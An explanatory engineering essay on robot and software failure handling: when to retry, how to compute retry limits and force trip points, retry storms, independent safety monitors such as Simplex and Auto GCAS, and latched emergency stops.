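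PLEXIL, AWS and VDA 5050 all leave retries off unless someone asks for them. This is a good default, because a programmer who forgets the field usually loses only some convenience. VDA 5050 also requires a robot to reach a position as precisely as it technically can if the order gives no permitted deviation.

PLEXIL's default for invariants is much less cautious. It treats a missing invariant as always true, so if a programmer forgets to write the force limit, the arm will not stop when the force gets too high. The right limit depends on the socket, so no language could supply it, but a tool could refuse to run a physical action until someone either wrote an invariant or stated that the action did not need one.

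### What a single error code loses

Suppose the arm makes 1,000 pushes, of which 50 miss harmlessly and 2 exceed the force limit. If the controller reports only "error" for all 52, the program above it can either retry every time, pushing two wedged plugs again, or stop every time, calling a technician to 50 sockets that needed only another push.

A system can also record how an action failed without using that information at a higher level. In Ingrand's example, the mission program that calls the take-off skill checks only whether the status is *success*, so it treats a drone that never left the ground the same as one that is in the air and unsafe, although the skill's definition names these outcomes separately.

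In PLEXIL, if any step in a *checked sequence* fails, the whole sequence fails, and its failure type is a broken invariant whatever the original cause. If the arm's push missed its depth, the step would record a failed postcondition, but the sequence would record a broken invariant, just as it would for excessive force. A program that treated every broken invariant as an abort would call a technician for a harmless miss. To avoid this, the plan's author has to read the failure type of the step itself.

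VDA 5050 has a similar gap despite its error levels. An action is FAILED if the robot could not finish it "for whatever reason", and this includes actions the control system itself cancelled. The state alone does not show whether the robot tried and failed or the control system cancelled the action. To tell which happened, the control system has to check its own record of cancellations and any errors the robot reported.

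The arm's report after a bad push should therefore give the force, the plug's depth and the attempt number as well as the outcome. An invented example might read, "Abort. Sideways force 23 newtons, limit 20. Plug 3 mm short of full depth. Attempt 2 of 3." The word "Abort" means that the controller must not use the remaining attempt, and the technician knows to check the socket for damage before clearing the stop.

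## When a retry is justified, and how many to allow

The arm's definition allows three attempts at each socket. Whether three is sensible depends on how likely the next push is to work, what resources it would use and what harm it could do. All of these depend on where the last push left the plug.

### A retry starts where the last attempt ended

A program solving a maze can return to the last junction and take the other branch, because the maze hasn't changed. Computer scientists call this backtracking. A robot usually can't backtrack, because its failed attempt has moved things.

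*Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) describes RAE, a program that carries out a robot's tasks by choosing among alternative methods, each with its own preconditions. In one example, a search-and-rescue robot needs supplies, which it can get by driving back to base or from the nearest robot that has medicine. If the drive to base fails, RAE's *Retry* procedure rules out that method, observes the world again and picks an untried method whose preconditions hold now. It doesn't reuse the list of options from before the drive, because the robot has moved and a different robot may now be nearest. If no untried method fits, Retry moves up a level and looks for another way to do the larger task.

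Ruling out failed methods stops RAE from repeating them forever, but it also prevents retries that would have worked. Patra and colleagues acknowledge this and say it can be complicated to work out why a method failed and whether that reason still holds. In their simulated delivery tasks, they had each failed action report whether it was worth retrying. An action with an unmet precondition was not, because the same command would meet the same obstacle. Other failed actions could be retried up to twice.

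In *Error management for robot programming*, Smith and Gini (1992) explain why methods for making software reliable transfer badly to robots. Those methods deal with "states of information, not states of the world", and restoring a robot's data does not put a dropped part back in its gripper. Smith and Gini's system ran an industrial arm and kept a record of events. After an error, it used the record to estimate where the parts were, then planned the moves from there to the desired state. They also gave it a spare part and a bin for unwanted ones, so that it could recover without retrieving the original part.

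The starting position alone can decide whether a retry works. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, trained a small robot arm to put a cube in a tray, using demonstrations that all began from the same home position. The skill worked the first time they ran it by itself. When they ran it in a loop, each attempt began wherever the last one had ended, and all five failed. They fixed this by returning the arm home between attempts. The plug-and-socket arm backs off and realigns before each push for the same reason.

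### How failures lower the odds

A *transient fault* may be gone by the next attempt, while a *persistent fault* will make every attempt fail until something is changed. The controller often can't determine which kind of fault it has encountered, but each failed attempt makes it more likely that the fault is persistent.

Suppose, in an invented bad batch, that something is wrong at each of 10,000 sockets. At 80% of them the fault is transient: the conveyor is shaking the board, and each push has a 70% chance of success. At the other 20%, a bent contact keeps the plug out every time, with low force and no damage. If the arm kept pushing until each plug went in, its results would be:

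| Push | Sockets still empty beforehand | Plugs that go in | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 5,600 | 56% |
| Second | 4,400 | 1,680 | 38.2% |
| Third | 2,720 | 504 | 18.5% |
| Fourth | 2,216 | 151 | 6.8% |

The chance that a push succeeds falls by the fourth push, even though the shaking is no worse. Sockets with transient faults drop out as their plugs go in, while all 2,000 sockets with bent contacts remain. Those with bent contacts make up 20% of the remaining sockets at the first push and 90% at the fourth.

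In general, let *q* be the probability that the fault is transient and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds if it is. A transient fault produces *n* failures in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and a persistent fault always does. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the fault is transient after *n* failures, and multiplying by *p* gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds:

P(success after *n* failures) = *p* · *q*(1 − *p*)ⁿ / (*q*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + 1 − *q*)

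A failure is stronger evidence of a persistent fault when the action usually works. If *p* were 0.95 instead of 0.7, the chance of success would fall from 76% to about 16% after a single failure. If *p* were 0.3, it would fall only from 24% to 22%, because an action that unreliable fails often anyway. If every fault were transient, the chance would stay at *p* however many times the arm had failed.

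The formula assumes that each push leaves the socket unchanged and that the arm does the same thing every time. If each push scrapes the contacts a little, the odds of success fall faster. If the arm tries a new angle, they may fall more slowly, because a contact that blocks the plug at one angle may let it in at another.

### Whether another attempt is worth it

A low chance of success can still justify a cheap and harmless retry. The controller should try again as long as

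chance of success × value of success > cost of the attempt + chance of harm × loss from harm

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a seated plug is worth 100, a push costs 5, and each push has a 0.001 chance of ruining equipment worth 10,000. The right-hand side is 5 + 10, or 15. The left-hand side is 38.2 after one failure and 18.5 after two, so the arm should push again both times. After three failures it is 6.8, so the arm should stop, and the correct limit with these numbers is three attempts.

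Small changes in the assumptions would change the answer. If the chance of harm were 0.002, the right-hand side would be 25 and the arm should stop after the second failure. If it were 0.01, the right-hand side would be 105, and even a push certain to succeed would not be worth making. If instead 95% of faults were transient, the chance of success after three failures would be about 24%, which would justify a fourth push.

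The value of success depends on what happens if the arm stops trying. If the board would otherwise be scrapped, a seated plug may well be worth 100. If a technician would otherwise seat the plug by hand at a cost of 30, success saves only 30, and even the second push isn't worthwhile, because its expected saving is about 11.5 (38.2% of 30).

The rule covers only the next attempt. That is enough here because the odds of success fall with every failure, so if the next push isn't worth making, no later push will be either. The rule can make the controller stop too early when the odds improve with time, for example when the conveyor is about to stop shaking. In that case, the controller also needs the option to wait.

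The rule also applies only after a failure, not after an abort. The 0.001 chance of harm is for a push from a known, safe state, and after an abort the arm is no longer in such a state. Suppose that pushing a wedged plug has a one in five chance of causing the 10,000 loss. The right-hand side is then 2,005, but if a manager valued an urgent order at 20,000, the rule would still allow the push at an 18.5% chance of success. The controller therefore has to check for an abort first and run the calculation only if there hasn't been one.

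### A robot with and without a retry limit

Telrandhe and Sharma tested a retry limit on their robot arm. It had two tasks that undid each other, putting a cube in a tray and taking it out, so it could practise without anyone resetting the scene. Under one rule, the arm attempted whichever task the cube's position allowed and asked for help only if the cube was out of reach. Under the other, it also asked for help after two failures in a row.

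| | No retry limit | Limit of two |
|---|---|---|
| **Sessions** | 3 | 2 |
| **Robot time** | 30.9 minutes | 20.1 minutes |
| **Successful attempts** | 37 of 47 | 21 of 32 |
| **Successes per robot minute** | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| **Human interventions** | 5 | 6 |
| **Interventions per success** | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The limit appears to have made things worse, but five sessions are far too few to establish that. The difference in success rates was not statistically significant, and five of the six interventions under the limit came from one session. The limit caused only three of the six. Most of the extra human time went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which could have happened under either rule.

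In the logs, when the arm had just failed to put the cube in the tray, its next try succeeded 8 times out of 13, or 62%, compared with 60% for all such attempts. In the formula's terms, nearly all of the faults seem to have been transient, so a failure did little to predict the next result, which may be why the limit didn't help. But 13 retries are weak evidence, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 82%. If a fifth of the faults had been persistent, the formula would predict a 37.5% success rate for retries, which is just inside that range.

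The same robot had earlier run into what looked like a persistent fault. At the end of a ten-minute session, it twice failed to take the cube out of the tray, each time hovering a centimetre or two above it. With no retry limit, it would have kept trying, at 48 seconds per attempt. Telrandhe and Sharma then retrained that skill with 25 more demonstrations that began from failure states, and in the later sessions it succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts. So the limit may have rarely been needed partly because they had already fixed the kind of fault it was meant to catch.

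They also replayed the logs under a rule similar to the one above. The rule estimated how much a reset by a person would raise the next attempt's chance of success, and called for a reset only if the increase was worth the person's time. If a second of the person's time counted the same as a second of the robot's, the increase had to be at least 17 percentage points. The estimated change was negative at all ten decision points, so the rule never called for a reset. A replay can't show what the robot would have done next, but it does show that a rule can use the robot's own record instead of a fixed number.

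A count of failures can at best detect a persistent fault, and it does not measure danger. Two harmless misses were enough to stop this robot, while a single attempt that swept the cube out of reach could do more damage to the session without reaching the limit. The plug-and-socket arm can wedge a plug on its first push, when its failure count is still zero. A retry limit, even one that ends in a lockout, keeps the arm from retrying endlessly on a bent contact, but only the force limit can protect the socket.

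### Repeating an action that may already have worked

The calculation so far assumes that the last attempt failed. If its outcome is unknown, a retry may do the job twice.

Retrying does no harm if the action is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. "Move the plug to full depth" is idempotent because an arm that has already done it will not move, whereas "Push the plug 2 mm further" moves the plug again each time it is repeated.

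Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, study the problem in software agents, which are language models that act by calling other programs. In one of their tasks, an agent asks a service to create an issue, an entry in a software project's list of problems. The request times out, and when the agent looks for the issue, it isn't there. There are three possible explanations:

- the request ended without doing anything;
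- the request is still running and will create the issue later;
- the service has created the issue, but the lookup returned old information.

Repeating the request produces one issue in the first case and two in the others. Liu and colleagues therefore consider a retry justified only if there is proof that the original request ended without effect, or if the service guarantees that a repeat cannot have a second effect.

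Services usually offer that guarantee through an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the client attaches to its request and the service records. If a second request arrives with the same key and content, the service treats it as the original request and does not act again. This works only if the original request carried the key and the service still has it on record. A request with a different key counts as new, even if the rest of it is identical.

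A key would help the robot arm handle lost messages. If a planner sends the arm a command to fill a socket and gets no reply, the planner can resend it with the same key, and the arm's controller can recognise the repeat. But a key can't show whether the plug went in, so the arm still has to check the socket.

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models use keys correctly, in two studies with 1,728 decisions altogether. In the first study, the prompt explained the rules for keys and gave the key of the original request, so the agent could safely retry with it. Some prompts also displayed a second key that was of no use, and the experimenters varied only its description. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, made 40 decisions with each description:

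| Description of the useless key | Retried with the right key | Retried with the useless key | Left the task unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The words "recovery key" may have prompted Luna to use that key. The pattern held with three new phrasings that suggested recovery and three neutral ones. Luna used the right key in 27 of 120 decisions with the recovery phrasings and in 113 of 120 with the neutral ones. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, used the right key every time in the original test.

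The second study offered no key and did not explain how reliable the lookup was. GPT-5.6 Terra and an older model, GPT-5.4, chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. Liu and colleagues don't claim that either choice was better, but the order of the options should not affect whether a retry is safe.

These results come from four artificial tasks with one decision each, and the models ran with their reasoning turned off. They show that wording can change a model's choice, but not how often this happens in real use. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Li in which agents worked through many steps. Li found no duplicates among 432 repeated requests that reused the original key while the first request was still due to finish. The duplicates that did occur came from requests with a missing or changed key. This suggests that ordinary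 code should store the key and attach it to every repeat, so that the model never has to choose one.

### When retries cause the failures

The stopping rule is based on the downsides of retrying for a single robot or program. In a computer service with thousands of clients, each retry also uses capacity that the other clients need. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" for this reason. They do little harm while failures are rare, but if requests are failing because the service is overloaded, every retry adds to the overload, a problem engineers call a *retry storm*.

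Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulate a server that can handle an average of 10 requests a second and whose clients send 9.5. A client that has waited 9 seconds sends its request again, up to three times. The load jumps to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returns to 9.5. Without retries the queue would then drain, because the server can handle slightly more than it receives, but with retries it had still not emptied 600 seconds after the spike ended.

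The queue persists because clients time out and retry. Once about 100 requests are waiting, a new one takes around 10 seconds to reach the front, and by then its client has given up and sent another copy. If every request were sent four times, 9.5 new requests a second would become 38. The server stays fully busy, but hardly any of its answers arrive in time. When Alvaro and colleagues limited new requests to 8 a second, the system recovered quickly.

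A failure that continues after its trigger has gone is called *metastable*. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Retries kept more than half of them going. The longest, at IBM, lasted over three days. In more than 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by turning requests away. The reports varied in detail, so Huang and colleagues sometimes had to judge what counted. Metastable failures are rare. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud company, reports that the usual safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud.

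Fixing the trigger of a retry storm does not prevent the next one. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the idea of metastable failure, as saying that the root cause is the loop that sustains the failure, because many different triggers can start the same loop. The main remedies therefore change how clients retry.

One remedy is to lengthen the backoff, or wait, after each failure. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula that Amazon's cloud software uses:

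delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 s, base delay × 2^*retry*)

Here *retry* is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. The base delay is 0.05 seconds for errors that usually pass quickly, such as a dropped connection, and 1 second when the service rejects a request because it is receiving too many. The random factor, called *jitter*, spreads out retries from clients that failed at the same moment and would otherwise all retry together.

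The software makes three attempts by default, and it doesn't retry errors that a repeat can't fix, such as an invalid request or denied permission. However, *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (2024), a study of faulty retry code, found that it is often unclear whether an error is worth retrying, and that programmers commonly test retry code too little.

A *retry budget* limits the total number of retries, which backoff only spreads out. Each AWS client starts with 500 tokens and uses 14 to retry after an ordinary temporary error. It gets them back if the retry works, and gains one token whenever a request succeeds the first time. If every request fails, the client runs out after about 35 retries. It then sends each new request only once until enough requests succeed to refill the budget. This has been the default since November 2026.

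The Amazon Builders' Library favors a budget over a *circuit breaker*, which stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. A circuit breaker removes more load, but the sudden switch between allowing and blocking calls is hard to test and can slow recovery.

A simpler budget caps retries as a share of all requests. Goh (2018) gives 10% as an example, but that would have been too high for the server that Alvaro and colleagues simulated. With 9.5 new requests a second and retries making up 10% of the total, the server would receive about 10.6 requests a second, and it can handle only 10. A budget has to fit the service's spare capacity, so for this server, which normally runs at 95% of capacity, the cap would have to be below 5%.

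Services that run language models have the same problem. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of retries on an overloaded server, describes a load test in which clients retried after 8 seconds and raised the load by 35%. The engineer who ran it then capped the queue at 150 requests, rejected the less important ones, and had clients wait as long as the server specified before retrying.

Retry limits also multiply when one program calls another. Amazon Builders' Library describes a chain of five services that ends in a database. If each service tries its call three times, a struggling database can receive 3⁵, or 243, times its normal load. Amazon therefore usually retries at only one point in the chain. The same can happen to the robot arm. If its controller allows three pushes per task, and the planner above it orders the task again after each reported failure, up to three times in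 all, the arm can push the plug nine times.

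## How an abort condition detects danger in time

The arm's force limit protects the socket only if the arm stops before the force does damage. The force keeps rising while the arm is slowing down, so the limit, or *trip point*, has to be lower than the force that would break the socket.

An abort has five steps. A sensor takes a reading, the controller compares it with the limit, the controller may wait for more readings to confirm the first, the motors stop the arm, and the arm moves into a safe state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the socket breaks at a sideways force of 60 newtons and that a wedged plug raises the force by 400 newtons per second. The sensor gives a reading every 5 milliseconds, which may be up to 3 newtons too high or too low. The controller stops the arm after two readings in a row above 45 newtons. In the worst case, the sensor reads 3 newtons low and the force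 passes the limit just after a reading:

| Event | Time since the limit was passed | True force |
|---|---|---|
| The force passes the limit, unseen. | 0 ms | 48 N |
| The next reading is above the limit. | 5 ms | 50 N |
| Another reading confirms it, and the motors begin to stop. | 10 ms | 52 N |
| The arm is at rest. | 30 ms | 60 N |

The arm stops just as the force reaches the breaking point, so 45 newtons is the highest limit that protects the socket. In general,

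trip point = damage limit − rate of rise × (detection time + stopping time) − sensor error

which for the arm is 60 N − 400 N/s × 0.03 s − 3 N = 45 N.

The limit can also be too low. If an ordinary push produces up to 30 newtons of sideways force, the sensor may show 33, so a limit below that would stop good pushes. The 20 newtons in the arm's definition was a placeholder, and here it would stop the arm constantly. The usable range is 33 to 45 newtons, and it shrinks as the arm speeds up, because a faster push makes the force rise faster:

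| Speed of the push | Rate of rise | Highest safe limit | Room above 33 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 N/s | 51 N | 18 N |
| Normal | 400 N/s | 45 N | 12 N |
| One and a half times | 600 N/s | 39 N | 6 N |
| Double | 800 N/s | 33 N | None |

At double speed no limit leaves any margin, so the arm has to slow down, at least for the last few millimetres. A softer wrist would also help, because the force would rise less for the same movement. The formula slightly overestimates the rise in force, because the arm slows as it brakes. But braking from double speed also takes longer, which offsets some or all of the overestimate.

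Curiosity's motor limits follow the same pattern. Rankin and colleagues report that each wheel motor can handle 10 amperes, that the software limit for driving is 5.25, and that the highest current in the first seven years was 4.422. The limit is therefore about 0.8 amperes above that peak and 4.75 below what the motor can handle, which is sensible for a rover that nobody can repair.

Even so, the limit would not have caught any of the rover's eight motor stalls, because the current stayed under 4 amperes in all of them. Most were detected because a motor stopped turning before reaching its commanded position. A limit with wide margins on both sides can still miss a fault that shows up in a different measurement.

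### Waiting for confirmation

Suppose that, besides its ordinary error, the arm's sensor produces a false spike once in every 1,000 readings. A 5-second push involves 1,000 readings, so a controller that reacted to single readings would stop needlessly about once per push. If it waited for two in a row, it would stop needlessly about once in every 1,000 pushes, and with three, about once in a million.

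Each extra reading takes 5 milliseconds, during which a real danger adds 2 newtons, so the trip point has to drop by 2 newtons. The arm could wait for up to seven readings before the usable range disappeared. Waiting for extra readings helps less than the arithmetic suggests if the spikes come in bursts, since 20 milliseconds of electrical interference would spoil four readings in a row. If one stray low reading restarts the count, waiting for confirmation can also delay a necessary stop.

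A delay matters more the further the system moves during it. On sol 472 Curiosity's tilt reached 12.3 degrees against a limit of 12, and the rover stopped after four consecutive readings above the limit. It takes eight readings a second, and its wheels move at no more than 4.2 centimetres per second, so it drove at most 1.6 centimetres between the first of those readings and the fourth.

Wheel slip is a harder case because the rover usually drives about a metre between measurements. Curiosity therefore has two slip limits. By default, it stops after a single measurement above 60% or two in a row above 40%, which gives moderate slip another metre in which to pass. The steering motors have a similar pair of current limits. The 4.5-ampere limit applies immediately, while the 2.5-ampere limit applies only if the current lasts 2 seconds, which could mean that a motor is overheating.

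Waiting longer before stopping can increase the danger. On sol 710 the rover was crossing rippled sand, and the drive stopped only after five consecutive measurements above 70%. By then the rover had commanded more than 17 metres of driving but covered less than 8. Pictures from the next sol showed the wheels about 9 centimetres deep in the sand.

Curiosity also has a faster driving mode that measures slip only once every 20 metres. Its engineers chose that distance by doing the trip-point calculation in reverse. They decided how deep they were willing to let the wheels sink, then found the longest gap between measurements that would stay within that limit.

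### Predictive and reactive checks

The force limit is a *reactive* check because it triggers only after the force has passed the limit. A *predictive* check forecasts the system's state and stops the system before it passes a limit.

The Curiosity rover has abort conditions that predict danger and others that respond once it has begun. When the rover chooses its own route, its software examines a map of the ground before each step and ends the drive if no step looks safe. On sol 324, the rover drifted sideways while reversing along a narrow corridor that the operators had marked as safe, and the software stopped it because the next step would have brought it within 2.5 metres of the edge. On sol 1751, by contrast, a wheel was already climbing a tall rock when the suspension angle reached 17.5 degrees, exceeding its 17-degree limit.

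A predictive check can miss a danger if its model is inaccurate or incomplete. Curiosity's route planner uses the shape of the ground and does not predict slip, so it may classify deep sand as easy to cross. The reactive slip check detects the sand only after the rover has started to sink.

Reactive checks can also give early warning if the limit is close to what the operators expect. On sol 472, the tilt limit was 12 degrees, well below the normal limit of 30. The operators had simulated the drive and expected a tilt of no more than 8 degrees. Exceeding 12 meant that the ground or the rover's position was not what they had planned for, not necessarily that the rover was about to tip over.

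Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the need for prediction with a car approaching a wall. A car that is two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is no longer safe, because it cannot stop in time. If *a* is the car's strongest braking and *d* its distance from the wall, its highest safe speed is

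*v* = √(2*ad*)

A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, can stop within two feet only if it is travelling at about 7 miles per hour or less. At 100 miles per hour, it would have to start braking about 125 metres from an obstacle, and further away if the system needed time to react.

Auto GCAS, a system that keeps F-16 fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, applies this idea in three dimensions. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover, and starts the recovery when that path, plus a safety buffer, would meet the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

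A simple altitude limit high enough to catch that dive would also have interrupted ordinary low flying. The developers had to avoid interrupting pilots who were in control, so in a 1995 study they had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. This 1.5-second window corresponds to the arm's range from 33 to 45 newtons.

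The arm could also estimate how fast the force is rising, add the expected rise over the next 0.03 seconds to the current reading, and stop if the total reached 57 newtons. A force rising at 400 newtons per second would still trigger a stop at 45 newtons, but one rising at 100 newtons per second could safely reach 54.

Noise in the force readings can trigger a false abort. Suppose the true force is a steady 25 newtons, and one reading is 3 newtons low and the next 3 newtons high. The force seems to have risen by 6 newtons in 5 milliseconds. The controller would predict a further rise of 36 newtons from the latest reading of 28, and stop a harmless push. Averaging over more readings would help, but it would add delay. Looking further ahead makes the problem worse, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the forecasts behind predictive checks can become less accurate as they get longer.

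### Why the monitor is often separate

If the same program both moves the arm and measures the force, one bug can cause a dangerous push and prevent the stop. The program may also be too complicated for anyone to prove safe, especially if it includes a neural network. Engineers therefore often put the safety check in a separate, simpler monitor.

The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to work by Seto and colleagues in 1998 and its use in aerospace to Sha in 2001, who described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". A Simplex system has three parts:

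- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified;
- a safety controller, which may perform less well but which engineers have verified;
- a decision module, which watches the system and switches to the safety controller when necessary.

The safety controller has to take over while it can still keep the system safe. *Certified Control* (2021), like several other works, describes this with two regions. It defines a safe region, which excludes outcomes such as collisions, and a smaller recovery region inside it, from which the safety controller can always keep the system safe. In the example of the car and the wall, the safe region is everywhere short of the wall, and the recovery region is every combination of speed and distance from which the car can stop in time.

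This arrangement lets engineers replace the complex controller without verifying the safety controller again, because the safety controller's guarantee does not depend on what the complex controller does. They still have to verify the monitor and the safety controller thoroughly. ASTM F3269, an aircraft standard, applies this approach to functions that are hard to certify by ordinary means. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on its second edition, explain that the monitoring parts must meet the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. Designers must also protect the monitor from corruption by unchecked data.

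Separate software on the same computer gives only partial protection. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly in every control cycle, and that a computer freeze stops both. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that moves them to a dedicated chip. For the arm, this could be a small processor that reads the force sensor and can stop the motors regardless of what the main program commands. It would still depend on that sensor, so if the sensor stuck at 10 newtons, neither the controller nor the monitor would detect a rise in force. Adding a second measurement, such as the motor current, would make the monitor more independent than adding a second processor alone.

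### Choosing a safe state

After the monitor trips, the system needs a safe state in which it can wait. Many ground vehicles can simply stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. Hobbs and colleagues give circling as a possible safe state for such an aircraft, and a safe orbit as one for a spacecraft.

Some machines can stop but shouldn't always do so. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway may avoid the danger ahead but be hit from behind. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually better, but getting there takes time, working steering and a view of the other lanes. If the fault has disabled the steering, stopping in the lane may be the best option. The designer therefore needs more than one safe state and a rule for choosing between them.

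Cutting all power to a robot holding a heavy part could make it drop the part on someone, so its gripper should stay closed and its joints should lock when the power goes off. If the plug-and-socket arm's motors hold their position after a stop, the plug keeps pressing on the socket with nearly the force that would break it. The controller should instead stop the forward movement, let the wrist give way until the force falls, and keep hold of the plug without trying to pull it out.

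Moving to a safe state can do harm. Auto GCAS's requirements put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. The system must not start a recovery during landing or in-flight refuelling. It must also stay off if a system it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation sensor could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

That is the opposite of the arm's rule, which is to stop when the force sensor gives no reading. The arm can stop pushing without knowing the force, but an aircraft can't safely pull up without knowing which way is up. ASTM F3269 deals with this before the flight by requiring that every point where the complex function is allowed to operate have both a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to add it or rule out operation there.

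### A robot that retreats and checks again

In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a predictive monitor, called a shield, to check the actions of a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In their simulations, the shield checks the next five actions, which take a quarter of a second. It predicts where the gripper and anything it is carrying will go, and calculates how close they will come to each obstacle. Objects the robot is supposed to touch, such as the one it has to pick up, do not count as obstacles.

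The shield blocks any action predicted to bring the robot within 6.67 centimetres of an obstacle. That distance is the largest movement over five actions plus a margin of 1.51 centimetres, so, like the arm's trip point, it allows for movement before the robot can respond. If the fourth action would come too close, the robot carries out the first three. If the first action would come too close, the robot carries out none, backs up and away from the obstacle for 0.15 seconds, and checks again with new images.

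Wang and colleagues tested the shield in 900 simulated episodes with a model already trained on safe demonstrations. The shield cut the share of episodes with a safety violation from 52.6% to 6.1%, but the robot completed its task without a violation about as often with the shield (25.6%) as without it (25.3%). In these tests the shield mainly replaced unsafe episodes with safe failures, which rose from about 22% to 68% of episodes. It did better on a real robot with an obstacle in its path, raising the number of runs completed without contact from 0 of 20 to 20 of 20.

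Moving obstacles could be harder to detect in time. Processing the camera images takes 171 milliseconds on average, and a hand moving at half a metre per second covers 8.5 centimetres in that time, which is more than the shield's distance threshold.

A blocked action in CarryOn does not end the attempt, so it is neither a failure nor an abort as defined here. The robot changes course within the same attempt, just as the arm may search around the rim of the socket during a single push. The robot can reasonably continue without permission because it stopped before it touched anything, and new images can show whether the way is clear. The arm could do the same if a camera showed the plug approaching at a bad angle, but not after the force had passed 45 newtons, because backing away and looking again might not reveal a cracked contact.

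CarryOn's later behavior is more questionable. A second model watches the camera images and judges how the task is going. It is instructed to report "failed" if the task looks unsafe, has plainly gone wrong or has become stuck. In every case the software starts an automatic recovery, then lets the robot resume the task even if the recovery fails and the robot cannot return to its fallback position.

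This may do little harm when the robot has dropped a carrot, but with a wedged plug it would amount to retrying after an abort. The shield would not prevent the retry, because the robot is supposed to touch the socket. To make CarryOn suitable for that job, its designers would have to add a separate "unsafe" verdict that the recovery software could not override.

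## Keeping a stop in force, and deciding who may lift it

The signal that triggered an abort often disappears once the system stops. For example, the force on a wedged plug drops when the arm stops pushing, so a controller that checked only the current force would push again. If each round of pushing, relaxing and realigning took 6 seconds (an invented figure), the arm could push the plug ten times a minute.

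The controller therefore needs a *latch*, a stored value that the abort condition switches on and only a reset can switch off. A stop that a latch keeps in force is a *lockout*. The arm's controller would apply this rule at every reading:

stopped now = force above limit OR (stopped before AND no reset)

Pressing the reset button has no effect while the force is above the limit. After the force falls, the arm stays stopped until someone presses the button. But if the button jams in the pressed position, the latch no longer works, and the arm stays stopped only while the force is above the limit. The controller should accept a reset only when the button goes from released to pressed. It should also store the latch where it will survive a power cut, so that switching the arm off and on doesn't clear the abort.

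### Emergency stops and protective stops

The red emergency stop button on a factory machine latches down when someone hits it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires the stop to last until a person deliberately resets the button. Until then, no start command may affect the operations that the button stopped. Resetting the button must not start the machine, so a restart takes two separate actions.

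ISO 13850 also requires a machine's instructions to tell users to find out why someone pressed the button before they release it. But anyone who can reach the button can release it without checking. *Intended resetting*, a guide from the switch manufacturer IDEC, points out that the standard does not require protection against unintended resets. IDEC recommends padlocks for jobs such as maintenance, where several people may be inside the danger zone. Each worker locks the pressed button with a personal padlock, so nobody can restart the machine until every worker has removed theirs.

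A *protective stop* is triggered by a safeguard, such as a light curtain that stops a robot when someone breaks its beam. The general rules for machine controls require this stop to stay in force until it is safe to restart, but require a manual reset only if the designer's risk assessment calls for one.

Whether a machine should restart automatically often depends on its layout. Suppose a light curtain covers the doorway to the arm's enclosure. When a technician walks through, she breaks the beam and the arm stops, but once she is inside, the beam is clear again. An automatic restart would set the arm moving beside her. The reset button should therefore be outside the enclosure, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. If the opening were only big enough for a hand, a clear beam would mean the hand was out, and an automatic restart might be reasonable.

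Safety software may let designers choose whether even an emergency stop needs a reset. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes a software block that can either restart automatically after someone releases the emergency stop button or wait for a reset. A designer who chooses the automatic setting has to require a separate start command elsewhere, or releasing the button could start the machine.

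The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, changed the requirements for restart interlocks and resets. It also includes a "normal stop", partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, according to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions. If operators press the emergency stop at the end of every shift, they will get used to releasing it each morning without looking for a cause, and may do the same after a real emergency.

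### Restarting automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed while the driver remains available to take over. When the driver must take over, the system warns them. If they don't respond, the car waits at least 10 seconds after the warning, then begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, slowing to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The car can begin the manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure.

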